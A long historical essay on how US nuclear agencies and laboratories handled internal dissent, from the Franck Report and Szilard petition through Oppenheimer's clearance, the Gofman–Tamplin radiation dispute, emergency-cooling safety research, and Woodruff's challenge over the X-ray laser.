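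The paper ends less confidently than this suggests. The historian Alex Wellerstein notes on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog that its last lines mention a "distant possibility" of some other kind of burning and call further work "highly desirable". Wellerstein also doubts that we can assume the scientists used exactly this reasoning before the first test, in July 1945. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote a report in 1943, but Wellerstein has seen only references to it. In October 1945 Teller told the physicist Enrico Fermi that the first test had been riskier than a hydrogen bomb would be, because the earlier conclusions rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". Teller was arguing for the hydrogen bomb at the time, so he had a reason to exaggerate the contrast.

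Before the first test, everyone who could check the calculation worked on the project or had clearance from it. Several very able physicists checked it, but they had the same nuclear data and the same deadline. Bethe explained the reasoning publicly in March 1946. That month Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in high-pressure physics, wrote a letter objecting to a planned underwater test. He thought that, to an outsider, the case for running even a slight risk of such a disaster looked weak. Officials forwarded the letter to Groves, but Wellerstein could not establish whether it changed anything.

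After the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley issued a public warning, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood published a new analysis in 1979, which found that no bomb could ignite the air or the oceans. Even if the sea held twenty times more deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen, ignition would take a bomb of 20 million megatons. Wood was a protégé of Teller's, so the check was not fully independent either, but outsiders could now read the calculation. The people who worried were wrong about the physics, and the scientists treated their worry as a question to calculate rather than as disloyalty.

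### The Franck Report

The project was less open to advice about how to use the bomb. On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson on atomic policy, recommended using it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. When Compton reported this in Chicago, seven Met Lab scientists formed a committee to study the question. James Franck, a Nobel laureate in physics, chaired it, and its members included Leo Szilard, who had conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933.

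*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations. It argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for international control of nuclear weapons and start an arms race, in which other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American lead. That forecast was good, since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, just over four years after the first American test. Nobody knows whether a demonstration would have made Japan surrender or prevented the arms race.

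Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, so he gave the report to an assistant. Compton attached a note complaining that the scientists had ignored the lives the bomb might save. Four days later, a scientific panel of Compton, Oppenheimer, Fermi and Ernest Lawrence advised that there was "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". On 21 June, the Interim Committee stood by its recommendation.

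The museum considers it uncertain whether Stimson ever saw the report. But documents in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) show that Compton, despite his own doubts, urged Stimson to study it, and that another assistant, George Harrison, sent Stimson a summary of its main arguments on 26 June. So Stimson probably did see the argument, though after his advisers had rejected it. In Helen Longino's terms, the scientists had a venue for criticism but almost no uptake. Compton had also commented on the report as the authors' superior and then helped judge it as a member of the panel. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted most of the report, later described a feeling of being behind a "soundproof wall".

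Secrecy continued to shape the debate after the war. When Rabinowitch asked to publish the Franck Report in 1946, Army censors required changes. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, found that some of the deleted passages were purely political. One deleted sentence contained nothing that could have helped anyone build a bomb. It apparently expressed a fear that other nations would see the United States as "a nascent Germany", and it was inked out so heavily that Wellerstein needed the original to read it.

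### The Szilard petition

Szilard next tried to reach President Truman with a petition. The first version, dated 3 July, opposed any use of the bomb at that stage of the war. The softened final version of 17 July, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Seventy people at the Met Lab signed, including Szilard. Some were prominent, such as the physicist Eugene Wigner, but 20 of the 70 were junior chemists, junior physicists or research assistants.

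The petition met a different obstacle at each site:

- **Oak Ridge:** Dozens of people signed before military authorities stopped it, arguing that the petition revealed that a usable bomb existed.
- **Los Alamos:** Teller received a copy but did not circulate it. Decades later he told an interviewer that Oppenheimer had talked him out of it, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). In a letter to Szilard in July 1945, however, Teller defended staying out of the decision as his own view, so the later account may shift some of the responsibility.
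- **Washington:** Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels. Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves. Groves held it until August, when Truman was still in Europe, and an assistant in Stimson's office filed it as secret.

Truman never saw the petition. Knebel and Bailey's *Secret Revealed After 18 Years* shows from the project's files that Nichols had urged Groves to forward such papers to the President. The official channel therefore ran through Groves, a leading supporter of using the bomb, and the petition stalled with him. Compartmentalisation had also limited the number of signatures, since people who didn't know about the bomb could not object to its use.

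It is less clear how many project scientists agreed with Szilard. Mitchell's *The First Nuclear Protest* cites a poll of 150 scientists in Chicago in which over 80 percent favoured a demonstration. But 69 of them chose "a military demonstration in Japan", which could mean an attack on a real target, followed by a new chance to surrender. Another 39 wanted a demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers, and 16 wanted a demonstration but no military use. Of the rest, 23 chose whatever use would be most effective militarily, and three preferred to keep the bomb secret.

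While Szilard was collecting signatures, Groves looked for evidence against him. On 4 July Groves wrote to Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, to ask what Cherwell and Szilard had discussed in 1943. Dannen (1995), in *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*, notes that any mention of secrets could have supported a charge under the Espionage Act. Cherwell replied that Szilard's security had been "good to the point of brusqueness", and no charge followed.

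Less famous signers had less protection. Two undated lists in the same archive file classify signers as "Important" or "Not Important" and give the dates when many of them left the project. Gene Dannen infers that officials used these lists to retaliate. That is plausible, but the lists don't show who ordered them or why. The Nuclear Museum reports that few signers continued in weapons work, many because they could not get clearances and others because they no longer wanted to do it. Without knowing how many fell into each group, we can't tell how many of these departures were punishment.

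### Rotblat's departure

Rotblat left Los Alamos in December 1944, and people often describe him as the only scientist to quit the project on moral grounds. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalled Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year he learned that Germany had given up its bomb programme, and he asked to leave. Pugwash History (2009) adds that security officers had a thick file accusing him of spying, and that he was not allowed to tell his colleagues why he was going.

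Rotblat's memory is the only source for the remark at dinner. Groves's biographer Stan Norris found that Groves visited Los Alamos twice that March, so the dinner is possible. The biographer Andrew Brown disputes Rotblat's stated motive for leaving. In the summary given by Wellerstein (2012), *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, Brown argues that the British wanted to end a row with Groves over foreign scientists, and that Rotblat, who had kept his Polish citizenship, was partly pushed out. Rotblat had said that his account left out personal matters of some importance.

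Both explanations may be partly true. In either case, his departure put no pressure on the project, because his colleagues did not know it was a protest.

### Oppenheimer's security clearance

During the war, Groves cleared some scientists despite doubts about their loyalty because he needed them. In November 1946, as he prepared to hand the project to the new AEC, he advised its chairman, David Lilienthal, that these scientists could now be dismissed. Wellerstein reads the exchange that followed as an attempt by each man to make the other responsible. The episode also shows why a clearance gives a critic little security, because officials can overlook a doubt for years and then act on it once they no longer need the scientist.

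Oppenheimer was apparently not among the people Groves meant, but his case followed a similar course. Groves had cleared him in 1943 despite his Communist friends and relatives, and the AEC reviewed his file and cleared him again in 1947. In October 1949 an AEC advisory committee he chaired opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, partly on moral grounds and partly because the known design might not work. Truman ordered the work to go ahead. The committee's technical doubts proved correct, and the hydrogen bomb tested in 1952 used a different design, which Teller and Stanislaw Ulam had proposed in 1951. People still disagree about whether the United States should have held back.

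In December 1953 Nichols, by then the AEC's general manager, sent Oppenheimer a letter suspending his clearance. Most of its 24 charges concerned Communist associations, but the last concerned his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. At the hearing in 1954, the AEC's lawyer used secret documents that Oppenheimer's lawyers could not see, and the FBI had been listening to their conversations with him. Groves testified that, as he read the current law, he would no longer clear Oppenheimer, because past associations were enough to create a doubt.

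The hearing board voted two to one against Oppenheimer. The majority accepted that he was loyal but found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb "disturbing". The AEC then voted four to one against him on 29 June 1954, a day before his consulting contract expired. Its majority based its decision on his character and associations, and said it was not punishing him for his advice.

There was a real case against Oppenheimer, since he admitted lying to security officers in 1943 about an approach made on behalf of the Soviets. Brian Martin's double-standard test compares how similar cases are treated. Other members of the advisory committee had also opposed the hydrogen bomb and kept their clearances, so dissent alone was not enough to remove someone. But Oppenheimer's past had not been enough to deny him clearance in 1943 or 1947 either. By 1953, security rules were stricter and he had made powerful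 enemies. The timing of the final vote is hard to explain as a way to protect secrets, because his contract was about to end anyway.

An employer who dismisses a scientist for unwelcome advice has to defend that decision, but a clearance board needs only a doubt about the person, which it can base on old facts and secret evidence. In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the Atomic Energy Commission's 1954 decision to revoke his clearance because the commission had broken its own rules and treated him unfairly. She did not decide whether he should have kept his clearance.

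## What happened to radiation and reactor-safety critics in government laboratories?

Oppenheimer's opponents removed him through a secret hearing about his loyalty. Fifteen years later, critics in the AEC's own laboratories were working on the hazards of civilian nuclear power, mostly with data that were not secret. The AEC paid for their research while both promoting and regulating nuclear power. The pressure on these critics came through staff, budgets and control over what they could say in public.

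### An estimate of 32,000 cancers a year

In 1963 the AEC asked the Livermore weapons laboratory to study how fallout and other radiation affect people. John Gofman, a physician and chemist who had trained under the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, set up the programme. Arthur Tamplin, a former student of Gofman's, led one of its groups.

Their quarrel with the AEC began when they tried to refute the physicist Ernest Sternglass, who claimed in 1969 that fallout from weapons tests had killed about 375,000 American infants. Tamplin concluded that this figure was at least a hundred times too high, but he still estimated as many as 4,000 infant deaths and 8,000 fetal deaths. John Totter, who directed the AEC's Division of Biology and Medicine, welcomed the refutation but thought Tamplin's figures were wrong.

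Walker's *Containing the Atom* (1992), an official history written with full access to the AEC's records, gives the fullest account of what followed. In August 1969 Totter suggested that Tamplin publish the refutation in a popular magazine and send his own estimates to a technical journal with expert referees. Tamplin refused, and the AEC did not stop him from publishing both together. Gofman described Totter's request as an attempt to make Tamplin "whitewash" the estimates.

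Gofman and Tamplin then turned to nuclear power. The AEC allowed the population an average dose of 0.17 rem a year from sources such as power plants. A rem is a unit for the biological effect of radiation. The toxicologist Edward Calabrese, in *The Gofman-Tamplin Cancer Risk Controversy*, traces this limit to a 1956 panel of geneticists that had considered inherited damage but not cancer. The panel recommended at most 10 rem of man-made radiation over 30 years and assumed that medicine already accounted for half of that. This left 5 rem over 30 years, or 0.17 rem a year.

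Gofman and Tamplin calculated how many cancers would result if everyone in the United States received the permitted dose:

1. From birth to age 30, a person would receive 30 × 0.17, or about 5 rem.
2. They assumed that each rem raises the cancer rate by 1 percent, so 5 rem would raise it by 5 percent.
3. The normal rate was about 280 new cases a year per 100,000 people, and 5 percent of 280 is 14.
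4. Among roughly 100 million Americans over 30, that makes 14,000 extra cases a year.
5. An allowance of 2,000 for younger people brings the total to 16,000.

Walker gives the estimate in Gofman and Tamplin's October 1969 San Francisco paper as 17,000 cases of cancer, not deaths. They later decided that each rem raised the cancer rate by 2 percent, which doubled the estimate from 16,000 cases to 32,000.

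Most of the uncertainty was in the second step. The reliable human data came from total doses of around 100 rem, and Gofman and Tamplin extrapolated in a straight line from there down to zero. This is the linear no-threshold model, in which risk is proportional to dose and no dose is entirely safe.

### The AEC's scientific reply

The AEC's best objection was that no such exposure could happen. Its rules for individual plants assumed a person standing outdoors at the plant boundary all day, every day, and most Americans lived far from any plant. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over reactor safety, most plants in 1968 released less than 3 percent of the radioactivity allowed in liquids and less than 1 percent of that allowed in gases. One AEC commissioner estimated that all the reactors then operating, under construction or planned would together cause less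 than one extra cancer a year.

Gofman and Tamplin admitted that nobody was receiving anything near the legal limit of 0.17 rem from nuclear power. They argued that the industry was about to grow quickly and that a legal limit should be safe even if people reach it. That is a reasonable argument for a lower limit, but it doesn't support a prediction of 32,000 cancers.

The AEC also replied that a dose spread over years probably does less harm than the same dose received at once, though the evidence was not conclusive. It pointed out that Gofman and Tamplin had no new data, and that other experts had looked at the same studies and found lower risks. Critics with no tie to the AEC included Marvin Schneiderman, a biostatistician at the National Cancer Institute, who thought the estimates were ten times too high even granting all their assumptions. Tamplin was also plainly wrong in saying that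 the existing rules assumed a safe threshold and ignored the build-up of radioactive material in food chains.

Later estimates supported the AEC on the size of the risk. Calabrese reports that about a decade later, scientific advisory groups put the risk at roughly a tenth of Gofman and Tamplin's original figure. That would reduce 16,000 cases to about 1,600, which would occur only if the whole country received the full dose.

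Gofman and Tamplin had much more success on the radiation limit itself. They wanted it cut by at least a factor of ten, and the AEC's own regulatory staff was already privately proposing deeper cuts. In early 1970 the staff's numerical limits were blocked by the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the powerful congressional body that oversaw the AEC. The AEC overrode the committee in June 1971 and proposed design targets about a hundred times stricter than the old limits. Its director of regulation denied that this was a response to Gofman and Tamplin. Walker thinks the AEC probably would not have defied the committee without the public pressure the two critics had helped create.

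### Edited papers and lost staff

In December 1969 Tamplin was due to speak at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Roger Batzel, an associate director at Livermore, pressed him to change his paper, especially a passage calling for a halt to the construction of nuclear plants. The AEC's commissioners had recently considered requiring laboratory scientists to get their public statements approved, but had decided against it. Batzel either didn't know about this decision or ignored it.

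Gofman and Tamplin later said the edits left little but "the prepositions and conjunctions". Walker calls that an exaggeration, because the paper Tamplin delivered forcefully repeated his main points. Calabrese retells Gofman's version, in which Livermore backed down after Gofman told the meeting's organisers that the laboratory practised censorship. If so, Batzel may have made heavy cuts that Tamplin then restored, and both accounts could be partly right.

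In July 1970 the *Washington Post* reported that Tamplin had lost eleven of his twelve staff. Gofman had lost two of twelve, which he did not consider a reprisal because other offices had lost as many. Livermore replied that seven of Tamplin's people had moved by mutual agreement and that the work of three others no longer justified its funding. All the AEC's laboratories were cutting their budgets.

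The other offices provide a comparison for Brian Martin's double-standard test. Tamplin's group shrank far more than those offices did, and managers decided that his work was a low priority only after he had criticised nuclear power. Walker concludes that the cut was "retaliatory in intent and effect", although he could not establish whether the commissioners ordered it. Seaborg had advised against firing Gofman or Tamplin. Walker's judgement is more credible because he wrote for the AEC's successor and thought poorly of the two men's science.

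Their manners don't explain the cut very well either. Gofman told an audience that AEC officials had not "a shred of honesty". He also sent insulting letters to scientists who disagreed with him, including one who was himself a sharp critic of the AEC. Livermore's director told him to stop writing libellous letters or leave. But Tamplin was usually the milder of the two, and he lost nearly all his staff while Gofman initially kept most of his.

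The accounts' dates are hard to reconcile. The Department of Energy's *Oral History of Dr. John W. Gofman, M.D., Ph.D* (1995) dates the AEC's sanctions to 1972, two years after the *Post* story. These were probably separate events. Calabrese describes Tamplin as the first target and says that Gofman later returned to Berkeley without his generous research funds. Gofman also blamed the AEC for the loss of money promised by the National Cancer Institute, though this charge rests mainly on his own recollection. Notes to another interview in the same series, the Department of Energy's *Radiation Biologist Marvin Goldman, Ph.D*, cite Totter's oral history for a conflicting view of Gofman's disputes with the AEC. Totter's objections in 1969 at least show that the AEC disagreed with the two men about the science before they caused it public-relations problems.

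### The no-threshold model becomes policy

In January 1970 Robert Finch, who chaired the federal council on radiation limits, ordered a review because of the questions Gofman and Tamplin had raised. The National Academy of Sciences formed a committee, whose 1972 report recommended the linear no-threshold model for estimating cancer risk. The new Environmental Protection Agency adopted the model and later extended it to chemicals that cause cancer.

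Tamplin treated the report as a victory, and it was one on the question of whether cancer risk rises in proportion to dose. Later estimates also used a proportional relationship, but they differed tenfold from Gofman and Tamplin's on how many cancers a rem causes.

Calabrese rejects the model as unproven and possibly wrong. He thinks Gofman and Tamplin got it adopted by frightening politicians instead of persuading scientists, and he notes that they wrote 14 papers in about three weeks before a congressional hearing. His own evidence suggests they had less influence than he thinks. The geneticists of 1956 had already used the model for inherited damage, and several of its supporters sat on the new committee, so Gofman and Tamplin probably caused the review but did not decide its result.

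Calabrese also suspects them of adjusting their assumptions to reach 32,000, because they elsewhere attributed the same number of cancer deaths to natural radiation. The match is less suspicious because, under a linear model, an extra 0.17 rem a year should cause roughly as many cancers as natural radiation, which in most places gives people between 0.05 and 0.20 rem a year.

### What emergency cooling had to do

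While researchers at Livermore argued about routine releases of radiation, others at Oak Ridge and the AEC's reactor testing station in Idaho worried about accidents. Shutting down a reactor stops the chain reaction, but radioactive decay continues to heat the fuel. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to get new water into the core before the fuel melts.

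For small reactors, engineers counted on the containment building to hold the radioactivity even if the core melted. By the late 1960s utilities were ordering plants of around 1,000 megawatts, while the plants already running produced 200 or less. In 1967 a task force under William Ergen of Oak Ridge reported that a melted core might breach the containment if emergency cooling failed. Public safety now depended heavily on emergency cooling, which nobody had tested at close to full size.

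The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) planned a Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT) in Idaho, in which engineers would break a coolant pipe on a 50-megawatt reactor in the winter of 1968 and let the core melt. Milton Shaw, who had taken charge of the AEC's reactor development in late 1964, stopped the work when it was about 10 percent complete.

Shaw had reasons for his new quality standards. Idaho National Laboratory's *The Shaw Effect* (2024) describes him as a former aide to Admiral Hyman Rickover, who built the nuclear navy and insisted on rigorous quality control. At another Idaho reactor, Shaw had seen a start-up team discover that all sixteen control drives had been installed backwards. He thought a test with unreliable parts would prove nothing, and that money was better spent on preventing a meltdown than on observing one. But preventing a meltdown depended on the emergency cooling, and his standards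 delayed the experiment that could have tested it. Suppliers missed deadlines or refused to bid, and construction stopped from May 1968 to October 1970.

The AEC also moved money from LOFT and other safety research to the fast breeder, a reactor meant to produce more fuel than it uses. The regulatory staff complained, but it had no research budget of its own. Between 1965 and 1970 the staff grew by about half while its caseload grew by about 600 percent, so it had little time to review the much larger reactors it was approving. It also lacked the data it had asked for.

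### What the researchers doubted

Between November 1970 and March 1971, a team in Idaho did run some smaller tests, called Semiscale, on an electrically heated model of a reactor core. The core was only 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. When the team simulated a broken pipe, steam pressure kept the emergency water out, and about 90 percent of it flowed out through the break.

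The result showed that the existing methods of prediction had missed something important, but not that real systems would fail, because the model differed from a real reactor in many ways. Idaho researchers doubted the computer programs that the AEC used to judge whether a plant was safe. Researchers at Oak Ridge worried mainly about the metal tubes that hold the fuel. Hot tubes might swell and block the flow of water, or react with steam, turn brittle and shatter when cold water reached them.

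The AEC at first kept the Semiscale results from the public and even from the Joint Committee. In June 1971 it issued interim safety rules, which took effect immediately and forced some plants to run at lower power. Idaho National Laboratory credits the rules to its own scientists, who had gone to Washington to argue their case to a reluctant audience. The AEC did act on their criticism, which Helen Longino would call uptake, though the public learned of the problem late.

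Shaw's division made it hard for researchers to pursue their doubts. Articles in *Science* in 1972 alleged that it had forbidden safety researchers to speak directly with the AEC's regulators. Many people in Idaho also came to believe that Shaw's managers were getting rid of anyone who dissented. Such a purge is harder to establish than Tamplin's case, because the layoffs came during general cuts and a change of contractor. But scientists there were afraid. Robert Gillette, who wrote for *Science*, described nationally recognised scientists meeting him secretly at night on a back street in Idaho Falls before driving him to one of their homes. One of his articles, listed in the notes to Idaho National Laboratory's history, was headlined "At the AEC the Way of the Dissenter Is Hard".

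### The hearings of 1972 and 1973

The Union of Concerned Scientists, founded in 1969 to oppose the misuse of technology, called the interim rules vague and demanded a halt to licensing. The AEC feared repeating the same dispute over every new plant, so it agreed to one national hearing on emergency cooling. The hearing began in January 1972, took 135 days over a year and a half, and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript.

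The hearing board was not neutral, since all its members were employees of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), as Ford and Kendall (1974) note in *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems*. The other participants included the AEC's regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers and eighteen utilities. Sixty citizens' groups took part as a single party, and Daniel Ford and Henry Kendall of the Union of Concerned Scientists prepared much of their case.

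But the groups could obtain documents and cross-examine witnesses. Internal memos showed that two AEC reviewers, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had warned before the interim rules came out that the calculations were too uncertain to be a clear basis for licensing. Philip Rittenhouse of Oak Ridge testified that he and many of his colleagues had reservations about the rules. As witnesses, researchers had a duty to give opinions that could have gotten them in trouble with the AEC if they had volunteered them to a reporter.

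In December 1973 the AEC announced final rules that lowered the highest temperature allowed for the fuel tubes in an accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit, largely because of Oak Ridge's tests on brittle metal. The laboratory critics were right about the temperature limit, and also that the AEC had relied on unproven computer programs and overestimated its safety margins.

The most frightening possibility, that emergency water would never reach the core, has less support. LOFT finally ran its first nuclear test in December 1978, opening two valves to imitate a broken pipe. The water reached the core, and the fuel stayed cooler than the computer programs had predicted. This was encouraging but not conclusive, because LOFT was much smaller than a commercial plant, and researchers continued running experiments there through the 1980s.

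Three months later, about half the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A valve that had stuck open caused the accident. The emergency system started as designed, but the operators misread their instruments and reduced its flow to a trickle. The containment held, and very little radioactivity escaped. Both sides at the hearings had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, so neither had paid much attention to this kind of accident.

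### Alvin Weinberg's removal

Alvin Weinberg, a reactor pioneer who had directed Oak Ridge since 1955, lost that position in 1973. In his memoir, *The First Nuclear Era* (1994), he recalled Chet Holifield, a leading member of the Joint Committee, telling him that if he was worried about reactor safety, it might be time to leave nuclear energy.

Weinberg also described a disagreement with Shaw over breeder reactors. He favoured one fuelled with molten salt, while Shaw was committed to one cooled with liquid sodium and had little patience with rivals. Weinberg felt that his style and his view of the future no longer suited the people in power at the AEC. His memoir is the main evidence for Holifield's remark, and we can't tell from it how much safety mattered in his removal compared with the choice of reactor. Weinberg did not oppose nuclear power, so his removal is harder to explain as a response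 to hostility towards it.

Some lower-ranking researchers reportedly left safety research before anyone forced them out. In *How Milton Shaw blew nuclear safety* (2010), a post on the blog Nuclear Green, the son of an Oak Ridge scientist writes that his father gave up safety research in 1964 because he expected pressure from Shaw. Shaw took over the division only late that year, so hindsight may have shaped the story. If some researchers did change fields for this reason, a list of dismissals would not include them.

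### Splitting the AEC

Critics of the AEC usually blamed its double role, and one compared it to "letting the fox guard the henhouse". LOFT supports this explanation well, because the division that developed reactors decided which safety research to fund, while the regulators who needed the results could only request it. In 1973 the AEC's new chair, Dixy Lee Ray, removed water-reactor safety research from Shaw's control.

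Congress went further with the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. It gave the AEC's research and development work to a new Energy Research and Development Administration, and its regulatory work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which opened in January 1975. Public distrust of the AEC helped the bill, but President Nixon had proposed a separate licensing agency after the Arab oil embargo partly to get reactors approved faster. The new regulator got its own research office. According to the OECD LOFT Project, it ran 36 experiments at LOFT before an international group took over the programme.

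The split did less for scientists inside the laboratories. Most of the laboratories went to the development agency and then, in 1977, to the Department of Energy, so a later critic in Tamplin's position would still have depended for staff and funds on an agency that promoted nuclear power. The department and the regulator both introduced formal procedures for dissent later.

The double role explains only part of what happened to Tamplin. The AEC's regulators wanted stricter limits than he did, and its commissioners had decided not to censor him. Much of the resistance came from the Joint Committee and from Livermore managers who worried about their laboratory's reputation.

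A separate regulator could also miss warnings that nobody was trying to suppress. After the Three Mile Island accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that similar malfunctions had already occurred at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together and passed on the lesson.

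## What happened to weapons scientists who challenged their own laboratory?

Tamplin and the reactor-safety researchers could take their case to journals, reporters and public hearings. A weapons scientist usually couldn't, because the evidence was secret. Two senior insiders still challenged their laboratories, with very different results. Roy Woodruff, who oversaw the X-ray laser programme at Livermore, thought that Edward Teller was exaggerating what the laser could do. He gave up his post in 1985 and later left Livermore. Robert Peurifoy, an engineer at Sandia, thought that some bombs already in service might explode in an accident. He retired as a vice president in 1991, after the government had accepted most of what he wanted.

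### Teller's letters and Woodruff's corrections

Livermore's X-ray laser would have drawn its power from a nuclear bomb. X-rays from the explosion would strike thin metal rods, which would emit concentrated beams in the instant before the blast destroyed them. If engineers could aim each rod separately, one bomb in space might destroy many missiles. Livermore tested the idea underground in Nevada, and Teller promoted it to President Reagan. In 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to defend the United States against missiles.

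The most detailed official account of the dispute is *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), a review by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. It begins with a letter Teller sent to George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, on 22 December 1983. Teller wrote that three quantities measured in a nuclear test were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions, and that the laser was ready for engineering.

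Six days later Woodruff drafted a correction. He wanted to replace Teller's phrase with "solid qualitative agreement", a weaker claim about how closely the results matched the predictions and how well Livermore understood the physics. He also wanted to say that the laser was not ready for engineering, because further experiments were needed to judge whether it would work as a weapon. Roger Batzel, Livermore's director, preferred that he not send it. Batzel argued that Keyworth was a physicist, had been briefed on the programme and knew Teller to be a "technical optimist".

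Woodruff still sent Keyworth and other officials a memorandum on the programme on 13 January 1984, and he met Keyworth a month later. But the memorandum was closer to Teller's letter than Woodruff's draft had been. Woodruff reported "excellent quantitative agreement with predictions" for two of the three quantities and called the agreement qualitative only for the third. He added that Livermore needed more data before it could judge the laser as a weapon.

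On 28 December 1984 Teller wrote to Paul Nitze, the chief arms control negotiator, and Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser. The letters were mainly about Super-Excalibur, a much brighter version of the laser. Super-Excalibur existed mostly in theory and had never had a nuclear test. Teller told Nitze that a single device "the size of an executive desk" might be able to shoot down every Soviet land-based missile, if the Soviets launched them into its field of view.

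In his draft reply to Nitze, Woodruff called such a weapon "Not impossible, but very unlikely." He wrote that even Excalibur, the original, dimmer design, could not reach its brightness goal that century with existing funds, though it might do so sooner with about $150 million a year. Batzel again preferred that Woodruff not send the letter. He told GAO that he had no problem with the technical comments but didn't want Woodruff asking Nitze for money, which was supposed to come through the Department of Energy. That objection was reasonable, but Woodruff could have met it by cutting the part about money. Batzel's earlier argument, that the reader was a physicist who would make allowances, did not apply to Nitze.

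Woodruff briefed Nitze in person for about two hours on 7 February 1985 and went through Teller's letter in detail, but left nothing in writing. He never got to discuss the laser with McFarlane. Teller had less trouble getting meetings, and in June 1985 he had an appointment with Reagan. Keyworth noted in *Dr. Edward Teller's Visit With the President* (1985) that it was supposedly to be "alone", and he expected Teller to talk mainly about the bomb-powered laser.

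### The measurement error

Woodruff's third complaint was about a briefing that Lowell Wood, Teller's protégé, gave the director of the Central Intelligence Agency on 23 April 1985. Woodruff objected to Wood's claims about the number of separately aimed beams, the energy the laser had produced and its efficiency. The claims about energy and efficiency relied on test results that Livermore soon found to be wrong.

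GAO's *SDI Program* (1986) explains the error as far as secrecy allowed. The laser's pulse was intense enough to interact with the instrument measuring it, which made the power readings unreliable. Livermore's own scientists raised the problem while analysing the data. Laboratory officials had presented results to the missile-defence office in June 1985 and returned in July with revised figures. The auditors agreed with the Department of Energy that the instrument did not have the "design flaw" a newspaper had reported, and none of the critics they interviewed doubted that the device had produced laser light.

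Those critics either worked on the programme or had reviewed it as peers, and some came from Los Alamos, Livermore's rival. Most supported the research in general but pointed out problems. Livermore found this mistake and told its sponsor within about a month, so it is hard to argue that the laboratory suppressed all bad news about the laser. Wood was probably not inventing his figures in April, because the programme's leader also believed them at the time.

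However, correcting a measurement was easier than correcting a forecast. Livermore's scientists could check a power reading against how the instrument behaved, but no existing data could settle whether Super-Excalibur would work. Batzel told Congress in February 1986 that no data supported the claim about the desk-sized laser, and he later added that no data refuted it either.

### Woodruff's resignation and grievance

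Woodruff asked for reassignment on 29 October 1985. He explained why in a grievance he filed in April 1987 with the University of California, which ran Livermore for the Department of Energy. The Los Angeles Times' *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says* quotes his complaint that staying would have lent "my personal technical credibility" to Teller's and Wood's claims. He said Batzel had broken promises to show him Teller's written statements and to bring Wood's work under his control.

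In his grievance, Woodruff also accused Batzel of punishing him after he stepped down. Woodruff had suggested a temporary move to a small intelligence unit. He alleged that Batzel then downgraded him to analyst, an entry-level position, and ordered that he get no assignments that would give him visibility. Woodruff chose to resign, but if his account is accurate, his treatment afterward was retaliation, because a senior manager who steps down voluntarily would not normally be moved to an entry-level job.

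A university official looked into the technical complaint and called it "a valid difference of opinion". The Department of Energy had two physicists, George Dacey and John Foster, investigate. They found that Teller and Wood had been optimistic but had spoken for themselves, not for the laboratory. Foster reported that the officials Teller and Wood had briefed did not feel misled. Dacey thought Batzel had been entitled to ask Woodruff not to put his views in writing, but conceded that the record would have been more complete with them. Neither investigator was much of an outsider, since Foster had helped found Livermore and had once directed it, and Dacey had been president of Sandia. Officials who had backed the programme also had little reason to say they had been misled.

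Somebody other than Woodruff mailed his grievance to a group of scientists who mostly opposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, and they made it public in 1987. Woodruff confirmed that the papers were genuine but called the release "totally inappropriate". The release also included a memo by Dennis Marino, who handled employee relations for the university. The Los Angeles Times reported that Marino had suggested getting Woodruff to make his complaint so bureaucratic that it "wouldn't sell" on the television programme *60 Minutes*.

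By July 1988 Woodruff had a better job, leading Livermore's work on checking Soviet compliance with arms treaties. But he had noticed "subtle" attempts to keep information from him and had put his house up for sale. The Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public* reported that Energy Secretary John Herrington visited the laboratory that month and said scientists should fight out such disputes internally, adding, "I put my money on Dr. Teller." Woodruff had spent almost two years trying to settle his dispute within the laboratory before he resigned. He eventually moved to Los Alamos.

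### What the auditors found

After the grievance became public, Representative George Brown of California asked GAO to compare what Teller and Wood had told officials with what the laboratory's managers had told them. The auditors found that managers, including Woodruff, had made statements similar to most of those he was disputing. In 1982 and 1983, for example, Woodruff attended briefings at which the programme's leader gave dates for reaching Excalibur's brightness goal. Those dates, which assumed funding that the programme never received, fell within the period Teller later gave Nitze.

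The auditors also asked Livermore scientists who knew the programme about the disputed statements, and found no general agreement. Most of those who gave an opinion on Super-Excalibur's timing thought it conceivable or not impossible that it would reach its brightness goal within a few years, especially with considerable support. This makes it less likely that the whole laboratory privately agreed with Woodruff, although he too had called Super-Excalibur "not impossible" as a weapon, before adding "but very unlikely".

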